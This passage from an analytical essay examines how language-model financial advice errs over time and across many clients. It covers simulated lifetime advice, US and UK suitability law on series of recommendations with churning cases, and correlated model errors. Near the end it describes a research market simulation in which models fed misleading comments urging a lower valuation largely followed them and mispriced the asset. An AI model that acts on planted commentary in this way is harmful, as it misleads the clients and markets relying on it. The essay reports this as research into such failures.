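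The same audit has newer evidence on capacity for loss. The researchers described each of 100 households eleven times, once for each answer on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, however young or rich. At 10, the models on average recommended putting 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 and over, so they did take account of how long a client has to recover. But an extra point on the scale raised the recommended percentage in shares by about the same amount for the poorest third of households as for the richest third.

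### A lifetime of advice

These audits compare answers but don't follow what happens to a client who acts on them. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated this by carrying the results of each year's advice into the next year. They had 1,000 American adults write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest, and kept the 952 prompts that passed their checks. Then they simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, with incomes, job losses and market returns based on US data.

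Each year, the simulation gives every simulated person a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old has $24,380 saved and takes home $62,223. GPT-5.2 advises keeping an emergency fund, investing automatically every payday and setting up a separate account for fun. The smaller model converts this into spending $44,378 and putting $5,400 into bonds and $12,445 into shares. The program then draws that year's market returns and any change in income, and the client asks again at 27. GPT-5.2 has no memory of earlier years, so the past affects its advice only through the client's current circumstances.

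In many ways the advice was good. A third of the respondents owned no shares and more than a fifth had less than $10,000, but nearly all the simulated people held diversified share funds and had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. Choukhmane says in Vereckey's MIT Sloan article *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the researchers were "somewhat surprised by how good the advice was", given the questions people asked. Only 40% of the investment prompts mentioned the person's attitude to risk, for example, so the model often had to assume one.

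The advice adapted poorly to changing circumstances and relied on rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 98% of withdrawals in retirement were no more than 4% of the client's assets, in line with a popular rule for making savings last. When people lost their jobs, their incomes fell by about half, and the advice had them cut their spending by about as much, even though they had sizeable savings. In the researchers' benchmark economic model, people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls.

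GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift with the market. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares double while the bonds stay flat. Shares now make up 75% of her portfolio instead of 60%, and a 40% fall in share prices would cost her 30% of her money instead of 24%. An adviser who wanted to keep her at 60% would tell her to sell some shares. In the March version of their paper, Choukhmane and colleagues compared the actual change in people's allocations with the change market movements alone would have caused. They found a slope of 1.01, which means the advice did almost nothing to offset the market. An earlier study found a slope of about 0.5 for real households. The researchers say this is because the model usually advises people on where to put new savings and seldom tells them to rearrange what they already own.

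This suggests that the swings Bakshi and colleagues found may take effect slowly in practice. Their prompts asked for the right percentage of all the client's financial assets. If people ask in their own words and the model mostly advises on new money, a changed answer about risk will redirect only this year's savings. But the two studies used different models, and nobody has tested the combination.

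A better prompt solved some of the problems. When the researchers gave the model the client's full position and told it to act as a professional trained in financial planning, only 9% of withdrawals followed the 4% rule, and spending fell less after a job loss. The drift remained, with a slope of 1.00.

A reviewer who read these answers one at a time could easily miss the drift, because no single answer causes it. Advice to put this year's savings into a sensible mix of funds is defensible every year, and nothing in the file shows that advice to sell shares was missing. Prompts written by women led to portfolios with about 3 percentage points less in shares than prompts written by men, a gap that few reviewers would question in a single recommendation. By age 60, that gap had produced 4.1%, or about $60,000, less wealth. Prompts written by people who had never used AI for financial advice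 led to 5.7% less wealth, mainly because the model recommended that they save less.

The simulation probably understates this kind of accumulation for individuals. Each simulated person gets a new prompt every year, usually from a different respondent, so the effects of odd questions tend to cancel out. A real client who raises the same worry every year would receive advice that leans in the same direction for decades.

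The researchers report wealth and spending rather than a measure of welfare, and more wealth is not always better. To reproduce the advice in a standard economic model, they had to assume a discount factor of 1.034, which means people value spending next year more than spending now. Most people are less patient than that. In their early sixties, simulated workers who followed the advice had $2.1 million on average and spent $53,000 a year, while those in the benchmark model had $1.3 million and spent $99,000. The cumulative error in this simulation was therefore too much caution about spending, which is harmful but leaves people wealthier rather than ruined.

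### Human advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, described ten fictional clients to 190 private-bank advisers in Western Europe and to ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked them to recommend one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest, for each client. The advisers' recommendations averaged 3.68. Given the same information, ChatGPT's recommendations were 0.19 lower and Gemini's 1.15 lower. The advisers answered in 2019 and 2020 and were used to very wealthy clients, so some of the difference may come from their experience or from when they answered.

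Human advisers who held more shares had real clients who held more, and were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. ChatGPT showed essentially no such bias, even when the researchers gave it an adviser's personal details and portfolio. Language models' advice seems to depend on what the client says instead. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as human advisers' advice was. A client whose answers waver may therefore get steadier advice from a person, though that advice may suit the adviser's tastes better than her own. None of these comparisons followed a human adviser through a series of recommendations, so they don't show whether one would have noticed what was happening to Helen.

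### Routes that remain untested

Drift is the route to joint harm with the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The models let portfolios drift, but the 4% rule would have protected the retired client whose spending grew by a tenth each year, since her original £12,000 was 4% of her savings. However, the survey prompts did not include repeated requests to spend a little more, and a model might give in to those.

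A model that neglects a client's capacity for loss is more likely to make recommendations that together exceed what she can afford, because her savings and debts show how much more she can lose. But Ross and Lo asked for a whole portfolio at once, so they did not test whether a series of recommendations would gradually use up that capacity. Bakshi and colleagues' audit shows that advice can change with what a client says on the day, as in the experiments on choices that people judge separately, but it does not show whether two such answers together leave the client with a worse combination than she could have had.

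Almost no tests of advice to clients cover oversized bets or dangerous interactions. The simulated people in *AI Financial Advice* cannot borrow, and the simulation leaves out decisions about insurance, housing and credit. It also assumes that job losses are unrelated to market returns. Helen's ruin could not have happened there, because she would have had no loan, and a recession would have taken her job and her savings at the same time only by coincidence.

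## How securities law judges a series of recommendations

Researchers have hardly tested how a language model's recommendations combine, but American regulators have judged combinations of trades since at least the 1940s, when the SEC was hearing cases about brokers who traded too often in their customers' accounts. The brokers earned a commission on every trade, so even when each trade was easy to defend, the commissions together could use up the money in the account. The rules that grew out of those cases require a broker to justify a series of recommendations as well as each one in it. Because of that origin, the rules still mostly measure how often a customer trades and what the trading costs.

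### The tests a broker has to pass

A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities, such as shares and bonds, for its customers or itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the SEC, sets standards for these firms and their brokers. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* contains three tests. Under reasonable-basis suitability, the broker must understand the investment and have reason to believe that it suits at least some investors. Under customer-specific suitability, the investment must suit the particular customer, given her *investment profile*, which includes her age, other investments, financial situation, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Under quantitative suitability, a series of recommended transactions must not be "excessive and unsuitable for the customer when taken together", even if each transaction is suitable in isolation.

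The rule also prohibits a broker from recommending an investment without good reason to believe that the customer can afford the commitment. FINRA's FAQ on the rule defines risk tolerance as the "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. A broker who relied almost entirely on the client's stated appetite for risk, as GPT-4o did in Ross and Lo's test, would be considering the client's willingness to lose money but largely neglecting their ability to do so.

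Since 30 June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has replaced Rule 2111 for people who invest for themselves or their families. FINRA's *Form 19b-4* (2020) explains that Rule 2111 still covers institutions, such as pension funds, and people who invest for other purposes, such as small business owners. The newer regulation includes a care obligation whose three parts match those of Rule 2111, but recommendations must be in the customer's best interest, not just suitable, and the broker must explicitly consider costs. Under the third part, in the current text of eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended transactions is "not excessive and is in the retail customer's best interest when taken together", even if each transaction would pass alone.

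The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the document in which the commission explained its decisions, leaves the number of transactions that make a series to the facts of each case. The SEC worried that a fixed number would lead firms to focus on the number instead of the customer. It also rejected a request from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, to judge each broker's recommendations separately when several brokers at one firm advise the same customer. A firm could then have avoided a finding of excessive trading by spreading the trades among its staff. By the same reasoning, a brokerage that offered an AI adviser could hardly treat every chat session as a new adviser with no earlier recommendations. However, the assessment always covers one customer's series, so it can't detect harm that arises because thousands of customers received the same advice.

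The United Kingdom has a close counterpart in the FCA's non-binding *COBS 9.3 Guidance on assessing suitability*. The FCA considers that a series of transactions that are each suitable in isolation may be unsuitable if the firm recommends them at a frequency that is not in the client's best interests. Frequency is the only ground it gives there for finding a series unsuitable. The FCA also recognises that a transaction might be unsuitable because it would result in an unsuitable portfolio, but only where the firm manages the client's investments, which excludes a service that only advises.

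The FCA treats borrowing differently. When an investment is linked to a loan or mortgage, the firm should consider the suitability of the "overall transaction". A regulated adviser in Britain would therefore have had to assess Helen's loan and her share fund as one decision. That passage would not have required the adviser to assess them together with her savings or her employer's shares.

### Control of the account

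Until 2020, the American test for a series of recommendations applied only to a broker who controlled the customer's account. A broker had "actual" control if the customer had formally authorised him to trade at his discretion, and "de facto" control if she routinely followed his advice because she couldn't evaluate it herself. The requirement came from fraud cases, where the SEC had to establish who was responsible for the trading. In 1945, the SEC reasoned that a broker could not be guilty of overtrading if the customer initiated the transactions.

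FINRA's *Quantitative Suitability* (2018) proposed to drop the requirement that a broker control the customer's account, two days after the SEC had left it out of its own draft. FINRA pointed out that the requirement in effect made customers admit that they lacked the sophistication to judge their broker's advice, even when the broker had clearly recommended far too many trades. Proof of control also wasn't needed to identify the responsible party, because FINRA already had to prove that the broker made the recommendations. The FINRA and SEC rules now both apply whether or not the broker controls the account.

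This matters a great deal for systems that only advise, such as the finance features of ChatGPT and Claude, which cannot move a client's money and so lack actual control. De facto control would be almost as hard to prove, because most people who use AI when shopping for investments check its advice elsewhere, and a defence lawyer would present that as independent judgment. Under the old control requirement, a client like Helen, who thought of her own questions and placed her own orders, would probably have lost before anyone examined the advice. Under the present rule, the dispute would be about whether a firm subject to the rule made the recommendations and whether, taken together, they served her interests.

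SEC staff say in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* that a broker-dealer's recommendation must comply with the regulation when the firm makes it, even if the customer carries it out elsewhere.

Transactions that the customer thought of herself don't count towards the series, even if she also receives recommendations. When a human broker telephones to suggest a share, it is usually clear whose idea the trade was. It is harder to tell with a chatbot, because the client chooses the subject. If Helen asks whether to borrow against her house and the adviser says yes, that is a recommendation. If she says she is borrowing and only asks how to compare interest rates, there probably isn't one, although a good adviser might have stopped her.

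Regulation Best Interest covers broker-dealers, so it doesn't currently apply to most general-purpose chatbots, which no regulator has licensed. Investment advisers, including most American robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty instead. According to the SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care*, that duty covers the adviser's entire relationship with the client, while a broker's obligation arises only when he makes a recommendation.

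Under the test for a series of recommendations, excessive trading can be a violation without proof of a bad motive. It becomes *churning*, which counts as fraud, only if the broker intends to defraud the customer or recklessly disregards her interests. Excessive trading alone is therefore the easier charge to bring over the output of a language model, whose intentions, if it has any, would be very difficult to establish.

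### Turnover and the cost of trading

Regulators use two ratios to decide whether trading was excessive. The *turnover rate* is the value of everything the customer bought in a year, divided by the average amount she had invested. The *cost-to-equity ratio* is a year's commissions and other costs, divided by the average value of the account after subtracting any loans. This ratio is the return the account must earn for the customer to break even.

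Suppose a customer has an average of $100,000 in her account, buys $800,000 of shares during the year and pays $25,000 in costs. Her turnover is 800,000/100,000 = 8, so the whole account changed hands eight times and she held each investment for about six and a half weeks. Her cost-to-equity ratio is 25,000/100,000 = 25%. She would lose money even if her investments gained 20% before costs, which would be an excellent year.

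A reviewer who examined the trades separately might not notice. If the customer made 40 purchases of $20,000, buying and later selling each holding cost her $625 on average, or about 3%. That is expensive, but a reviewer could excuse it for a share with good prospects. The ratios are related by

cost-to-equity = turnover × cost per dollar of purchases,

which here is 8 × 3.125% = 25%. The second factor appears in every trade, but the first appears only in the series.

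SEC and federal court decisions customarily treat a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as evidence of excessive trading, but not as limits. Neither number appears in Rule 2111 or Regulation Best Interest, and Rule 2111 provides that no single test defines excessive activity. FINRA's 2018 notice cites a case in which a turnover of 3.21 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% were excessive for customers with conservative aims, and another in which a turnover of 2.10 helped support a finding of excessive trading. But in a 1989 case, a turnover of 9.6 was not excessive because the customers wanted to speculate and could withstand the losses. A pattern of selling investments soon after buying them, reinvesting the money and selling again can be enough on its own to show excessive trading.

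So a customer's capacity for loss already affects how much trading the law allows. But the cost ratio works best where trading is expensive. If buying and selling costs 0.1% instead of 3%, a turnover of 8 costs only 0.8% of the account a year, and turnover would have to reach 200 for costs to reach 20%. An AI adviser whose clients trade almost for free could recommend a long run of pointless trades that would show up in turnover but leave the cost ratio well below the warning level.

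### Three enforcement cases

FINRA's first case under Regulation Best Interest, in 2022, concerned Charles Malico, who recommended more than 350 trades to one customer in 17 months. Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action* (2022) describes the customer as a 63-year-old with an income of about $100,000 and liquid wealth of about $50,000. The trades cost the customer more than $54,000, though his account held less than $30,000 on average, and the annual cost-to-equity ratio was over 158%.

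That works out at roughly $150 a trade, and the customer lost about $17,500. That loss is probably after costs, in which case the trades gained about $36,000 before costs. A reviewer who looked only at Malico's choice of investments might have thought he chose well. FINRA fined him $5,000 and suspended him for six months, and a separate settlement required his firm to compensate the customer. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Settles Its First Reg BI Action* notes that he accepted the findings without admitting or denying them.

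Malico worked at the time for Network 1, a brokerage that had asked the SEC to exempt customers who like to trade actively. The SEC had refused, saying that a broker may consider this preference but must still reasonably believe that the series of recommendations is in the customer's best interest. InvestmentNews' *Finra slaps $5,000 fine on ex-broker in first Reg BI enforcement action* (2022) reports that a former head of enforcement thought the case showed FINRA had gained more latitude to pursue excessive trading.

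In June 2026, FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers, and barred its two founders from the industry. They had recommended a strategy of frequent trades, meant to anticipate market movements, for 20 customer accounts. When it announced the settlement, FINRA put the customers' costs at about $2 million and their losses at about $2.7 million. One account would have needed a 111% annual return to break even. Orrick's *FINRA expels member firm and bars co-founders for alleged churning* (2026) adds that turnover reached 17.33 and that the conduct lasted from February 2018 to October 2023.

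FINRA found that several of the accounts had been churned, and that the firm's supervisors had ignored the cost ratios and automated reports that could have alerted them. Anyone with the account statements could have calculated those ratios in a few minutes. FINRA suspended two supervisors from supervisory work for three months and fined each $5,000. The firm and all four individuals settled without admitting or denying the findings. The expulsion probably changed little, because the firm was "already dead in the water" (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*).

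The largest of the three cases is undecided. In December 2025, FINRA filed a complaint alleging that Spartan Capital Securities, another New York brokerage, had built its business on excessive trading and churning. The allegations cover 114 accounts, 53 of them belonging to senior customers, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Charges Spartan Capital CEO and CCO With Fraud*. FINRA's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2026) sets the hearing for dates between 11 January and 26 February 2027. When the order was issued, one of the accused, former branch manager Frederick Cammarano, was close to a settlement. FX News Group's *FINRA suspends, fines former Spartan Capital Securities’ branch manager* reports that FINRA has penalised him.

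In November 2026, FINRA imposed penalties of $3.18 million on Spartan and suspended its owner for two years. Kelly (2026), in *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million, charges pre-IPO fraud, Reg BI violations*, says the penalties were for fraud involving pre-IPO shares and for breaches of Regulation Best Interest. The fraud charges apparently came from a different complaint, which FINRA filed in March 2026, so the penalties are not evidence for the churning allegations.

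| Case | Period of trading | Accounts | Trading costs | Customers' losses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malico | July 2020 to November 2021 | 1 | over $54,000 | over $17,500 | Settled in 2022 |
| Reid & Rudiger | February 2018 to October 2023 | 20 | about $2 million | about $2.7 million | Settled in June 2026 |
| Spartan Capital | 2018 to April 2022 | 114 | nearly $10 million (alleged) | nearly $8 million (alleged) | Hearing scheduled for early 2027 |

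The ratios in the two settled cases are several times the usual warning levels, so they give little indication of where the limit lies. Enforcement can also be slow. The trading at issue in the Spartan complaint ended almost five years before the scheduled hearing, and a widely used chatbot could advise a great many people in that time.

### One recommendation or the whole portfolio

The ratios measure activity, not whether a customer's investments make sense together. The main guidance on that is FINRA's answer to question 3.11 in its Rule 2111 FAQ, on whether a broker may base recommendations on the customer's overall portfolio, including investments at other firms. FINRA answers that suitability applies "on a recommendation-by-recommendation basis", but that a broker may consider the whole portfolio if he knows what is in it and the customer agrees. The firm should keep evidence of that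 agreement.

This allows a broker to recommend, say, a small and risky technology fund to a cautious customer whose other savings are very safe. The fund alone would not match her profile, but her portfolio would still match it after the purchase. The broker cannot justify the purchase this way if the customer wants every investment to fit her profile, if he doesn't know her other holdings, or if there are signs that his information about them is wrong.

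If a customer declines to provide information, the broker may not guess. He must work from what he knows and consider whether that is enough to recommend anything. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the language model generally gave advice even when the prompt left out the person's attitude to risk. Linked accounts would help, but OpenAI warns that accounts may be missing or out of date. A warning like that should stop a broker from relying on the portfolio to justify a risky recommendation.

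Trust law judges the investments of a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit, as a portfolio. American courts used to examine them one at a time. In 1974, New York's highest court said that a rise in a trust's total value does not excuse imprudence in a single investment. The *prudent investor rule* reversed that approach. Its best-known version is the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form. The Act requires courts to evaluate each investment as part of the whole portfolio and of an overall strategy with suitable aims for risk and return. Under the Act, no type of investment is imprudent in itself.

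The reason is mathematical. Suppose a trust holds a share fund whose yearly returns have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of 15%. The trustee moves a fifth of the money into an asset with a standard deviation of 30%. If the two have a correlation of −0.3, so that the new asset tends to do well when the fund does badly, the standard deviation of the portfolio is

√(0.8² × 15² + 0.2² × 30² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.3) × 15 × 30) = √136.8 ≈ 11.7%.

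The trustee has made the trust safer by adding an asset twice as volatile as the fund. If the correlation had been 0.9, the same purchase would have raised the trust's volatility to 17.6%. A reviewer who looked only at the new asset could not tell these cases apart.

A trustee can also breach the prudent investor rule by buying something that looks safe, such as more shares in a solid company that already makes up most of the trust. Trustees must diversify unless there are special circumstances, and the Act says they should consider the beneficiaries' other resources, which for Helen would include her salary. FINRA's answer 3.11 is weaker in this respect because it lets the broker use the portfolio to defend a recommendation but does not itself require him to judge every recommendation that way.

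The difference makes sense because a trustee holds the whole fund and has a continuing duty to look after it, while a broker may see only a small part of a customer's wealth and speak to her twice a year. An AI adviser with access to all of a client's accounts has information closer to a trustee's, even if it has no power to trade. So far, the law has mostly based the stricter duty on the adviser's legal role, not on how much information the adviser has.

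### Cheap advice that concentrates risk

Suppose the client who put a tenth of his £100,000 into each of five travel businesses had an American broker, and that all five investments were securities. If he kept all his money in one account and paid £10 a trade, his turnover was 0.5 and his cost-to-equity ratio was 0.05%. Neither figure would attract attention, yet he lost half his wealth in an epidemic. It is doubtful whether the test for a series covers him.

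The rule's history suggests that it covers only excessive trading. FINRA has explained that quantitative suitability "simply codifies excessive trading cases". When the SEC adopted its own version, it wrote of the "recommended frequency of trading" and equated a series of recommended transactions with the level of trading. The established signs of a breach are turnover, cost and rapid buying and selling, and Malico, Reid & Rudiger and Spartan all fit that description. A broker who studied the rule, the SEC's explanation and the cases would have no warning that five cheap purchases in a year could be a breach. It would be unfair to punish him under a test that regulators had always described as a test for excessive trading.

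The wording of Regulation Best Interest, however, suggests that a series can breach the rule for reasons other than the frequency and cost of trading. Rule 2111 forbids a series that is "excessive and unsuitable", which suggests that a breach requires both. Under the newer regulation, the series must not be excessive and must also be in the customer's best interest when taken together. If only frequency and cost mattered, the second condition would add little. The broker must also judge the series against the customer's investment profile, which includes his other investments and his financial situation. Five investments that a single event could wipe out are not in the interest of someone who cannot afford to lose half his money, however cheaply he bought them. The SEC's refusal to define a series also supports this reading, since it wanted firms to consider the customer's interests and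 not just count trades.

The second argument fits the wording better, but a tribunal that gave weight to the SEC's explanation would probably prefer the first. None of the three enforcement cases tests which argument is correct.

The answer may matter less than it seems to, because the customer-specific test covers much of this harm. When the broker recommends the third travel investment, the client's profile already includes the first two. The broker has to ask whether another one suits someone who owns those, and it may not. InvestmentNews' *SEC drops final Reg BI staff bulletin, covering duty of care* reports that the SEC's staff expect brokers to understand a product's role in the investor's overall portfolio. FINRA expects a firm to document its reasons if it advises a customer to keep an overly concentrated position. In securities law, then, a recommendation is individually defensible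 only if the broker can defend it in light of what the client already owns, so a reviewer who ignores the earlier purchases applies a weaker standard than the law does.

The rules still don't cover several kinds of joint harm. A broker can generally meet his duty to learn about the customer by asking her, and he may rely on her answers unless something suggests they are wrong. If she forgets to mention a loan, he may not be at fault. The rules also apply only to securities and strategies that involve them. The couple who cancelled their insurance and gave up a salary received no recommendation about a security, so neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest would have applied to them.

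Another gap is that Rule 2111 covers an explicit recommendation to keep an investment but not a failure to recommend selling it. A recommendation to keep an investment also normally creates no duty to review it later. A broker who let portfolios drift with the market, as GPT-5.2 did in the same simulation of lifelong advice, would therefore be hard to fault under that rule. An investment adviser whose duty covers the whole relationship would find the drift harder to defend.

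The law judges a recommendation by the circumstances when the broker made it, so the first two travel investments remain suitable even after the later ones make them part of a dangerous combination. If the broker should have stopped after two, he is at fault for only the last three, even though all five lost the same amount.

If a single American brokerage had given Helen all three recommendations, a regulator would have a reasonable case, but not mainly under the test for a series, because she bought only two funds and kept some shares, so her turnover and costs were low. Recommendation A might be judged suitable, since she had a salary and almost no debt at the time. Recommendation B would be harder to defend. FINRA treats advice to buy securities with money borrowed against a home as an investment strategy that must suit the customer, and the firm knew that her savings were no longer in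 the bank, because it had advised her to move them. Recommendation C explicitly advised her to keep her shares, so it also counts as a strategy, and the firm would have to show that it had considered how much she already depended on her employer.

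## How the same advice to many clients becomes a shared loss

The legal test for a series cannot detect a loss that clients suffer because many of them received the same advice. Such a loss can build up because the clients' advisers make the same errors or because the clients' own trades move the price against them.

### Why common errors don't average out

Suppose a million clients each ask an adviser what percentage of their savings to hold in shares, and there is a right answer for each of them. The adviser's error is the percentage it recommends minus the right one. The errors average zero over time and have a standard deviation, σ, of 10 percentage points. Most clients could tolerate an error of that size. The market responds to the average error across all the clients, because that determines how far their total purchases are above or below the right amount.

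To find how large the average error of *N* advisers tends to be, we first add the errors up. The variance of the sum consists of *N* separate variances, each σ², and a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of different advisers, where ρ is the correlation between two advisers' errors. There are *N*(*N* − 1) such pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

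The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same however many advisers there are. If the million errors are independent, ρ is zero and the typical average error is 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01 points. If ρ is 0.5, the typical average error is √50, or about 7 points. If each client has savings of £50,000, together they would misplace about £5 million in the first case and £3.5 billion in the second.

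Adding advisers helps little when their errors are correlated. With ρ at 0.5, the typical average error is 8.7 points for two advisers, 7.4 for ten and 7.1 for a million. Even a correlation of 0.01, which no reviewer would notice by comparing two clients' files, leaves an average error of 1 point among a million clients, a hundred times what independent errors would leave. If every adviser also recommends 5 points too much in shares year after year, that constant bias is added to these errors.

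### How alike language models are

The correlation of 0.5 is close to one that researchers have measured. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, because a good trader buys underpriced assets. This left the model's response to everything else.

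These remainders moved together. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many such models traded side by side, which implies a correlation of about a half. Pairs of more capable models were also more alike. Capability, measured by general tests unrelated to trading, accounted for roughly half of the variation in how alike the 21 pairs were. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

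The trend is less certain than it looks from the statistics. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. A weak model whose answers are partly random will correlate poorly with any other, so some of the trend may come from stronger models being less erratic. A remainder is not necessarily an error, since a trader may have good reasons to respond to a market trend or an analyst. The models, which range from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, are well behind the best now in use.

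Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared architectures, and another study that year found that more capable models agree more often on wrong answers. The models were answering test questions, not giving financial advice, but a client who asks a second chatbot to check the first should expect it to repeat some of the same mistakes.

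*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm, or several very similar ones, by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that it can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces, because everyone who uses it makes the same errors. The variance formula illustrates how this can happen. Suppose human advisers' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.1, while a language model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5. Each client gets a more accurate answer from the model. But across a very large number of clients, the typical size of the average error is √(0.1 × 225), or 4.7 points, with the humans and 7.1 points with the model.

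The result depends on how independent the human advisers' errors are. Advisers read the same newspapers and attend the same courses. If the correlation between their errors were 0.3, their average error would be 8.2 points, and the model would be better for the market as well as for each client. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for human financial advisers and language models on the same clients, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

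### When clients' trades move the price

Clients can also suffer a shared loss without any error in the advice to each of them. Suppose many clients hold the same fund at a price of 100, and a chatbot has advised each of them to sell if it falls by 5%. This is a common precaution, and it works for a single client. If bad news takes the price to 95, she sells and loses 5.

Now suppose they all follow the advice, and buyers are scarce enough that the price falls 2 points each time a tenth of the clients sell. Their sales take the price from 95 to 75, and they receive about 85 on average, so a rule meant to limit the loss to 5 has produced a loss of 15. If the chatbot had given a tenth of the clients a limit of 5%, another tenth a limit of 10%, and so on, the first group's sales would have taken the price only to 93. The next group would not have sold until it reached 90, so the selling would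 have stopped.

If there are a million clients, each one's sale lowers the price by only 0.00002 points. Without any one recommendation, every other client would lose almost exactly as much, but without all of them the price would have stayed at 95. The clients' portfolios only need to overlap enough, like those GPT-5.4 built for different clients in Ross and Lo's test; they don't have to be identical.

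In other cases the selling goes in rounds, as each fall prompts more clients to sell. If every 1-point fall leads to sales that lower the price by another *k* points, an initial fall of 1 point grows to

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

A fall of 10 points becomes about 14 when *k* is 0.3 and 20 when *k* is 0.5. If *k* reaches 1, the selling continues until the clients have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

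Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use a multiplier of this form for institutional investors. They replace *k* with a quantity that rises with the share of institutions using AI, the correlation between their AI systems' signals, and the extent to which the systems' predictions change the values they are predicting. They estimate this quantity at between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. These figures come from their model, not from observed losses. They infer one input, an adoption rate of about 70%, from the growing similarity of institutions' reported holdings, which can have other causes, such as the popularity of index funds. In their model, correlated signals make prices more volatile but multiply losses only if the predictions also affect the values being predicted.

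A shared rule can also steady a market. Suppose a client wants to keep 60% of her money in shares, and has £60,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds. If shares fall by 20%, they make up only 54.5% of what she has left, and an adviser who holds her to that target will tell her to buy £4,800 more. A million such clients with the same adviser would buy £4.8 billion of shares in a falling market. Robo-advisers would provide this support, but GPT-5.2, which hardly rebalanced in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, would not. Whether the advice is to buy or sell therefore matters as much as whether clients share it.

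### A simulated market

Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market to see what their similarity does to prices. The market had one asset, whose fair value the researchers set at 100 and changed to 120 in round 33 and to 90 in round 66 of 100. In each run, some of the traders were copies of a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model, and the others bought and sold at random. After each round the price changed according to

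new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders,

where δ is larger in a thin market, in which a given order moves the price further.

At first the models improved the market. They received a noisy signal of the fair value and traded towards it, and the price followed the fair value more closely as their number grew. When every trader was a language model, the remaining gap between the price and the fair value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on the general tests but did worst, because it placed smaller orders for the same gap. Copies of the same model behaved much alike, which helped because they were trading towards the fair value.

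Then the researchers gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. Suppose the price is 100 and the fair value has just risen to 120. A model that believes the comments puts the true value at about 92 to 96, so it sells an asset it should buy. With neutral comments, every order the models placed had moved the price towards fair value. With misleading comments and only language models trading, that share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The average gap between price and fair value rose to five to seven times the gap when all the traders acted at random.

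Adding more copies of a model made the mispricing worse because they all read the same comments. Each copy followed a coherent argument from the only commentary it had, and a reviewer who examined one of its trades alongside that commentary might well have found the trade defensible.

The simulation differs greatly from a town full of people asking a chatbot about their pensions. It has only one asset, so there are no other prices that might absorb or spread the shock. The comments were unanimous, came every round and told the models what to do, so the reversal may partly reflect obedience rather than a failure of judgment. The traders that were not language models acted at random, whereas professionals in a real market would profit by buying from models that sold too cheaply. Each run used only one kind of model, and each condition with misleading comments had only three runs. The models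 also traded on their own account, while people who receive advice may ignore it or act on it weeks later. Ross and colleagues describe the market as simplified and note that they did not test how the effect changes with the number of traders.

### Whether a mix of models would help

The natural remedy is for clients to use different models, but how much this helps depends on where the common errors come from. In the arithmetic set out by Ross and colleagues, a model's error has three parts. One is common to its family (models with the same design and training), one comes from circumstances that affect every family, such as news that they all use, and the rest is specific to the individual answer. If these parts contribute 20, 30 and 50, in that order, to a variance of 100, and all the clients use one family, the first two parts don't average out and the typical average error is √50, or 7.1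 points. If the clients use a great many families, only the 30 remains and the error is 5.5 points, so variety helps but leaves most of the error. Ross and colleagues expect it to help even less, since in their test two models from the same company were no more alike than two from different companies.

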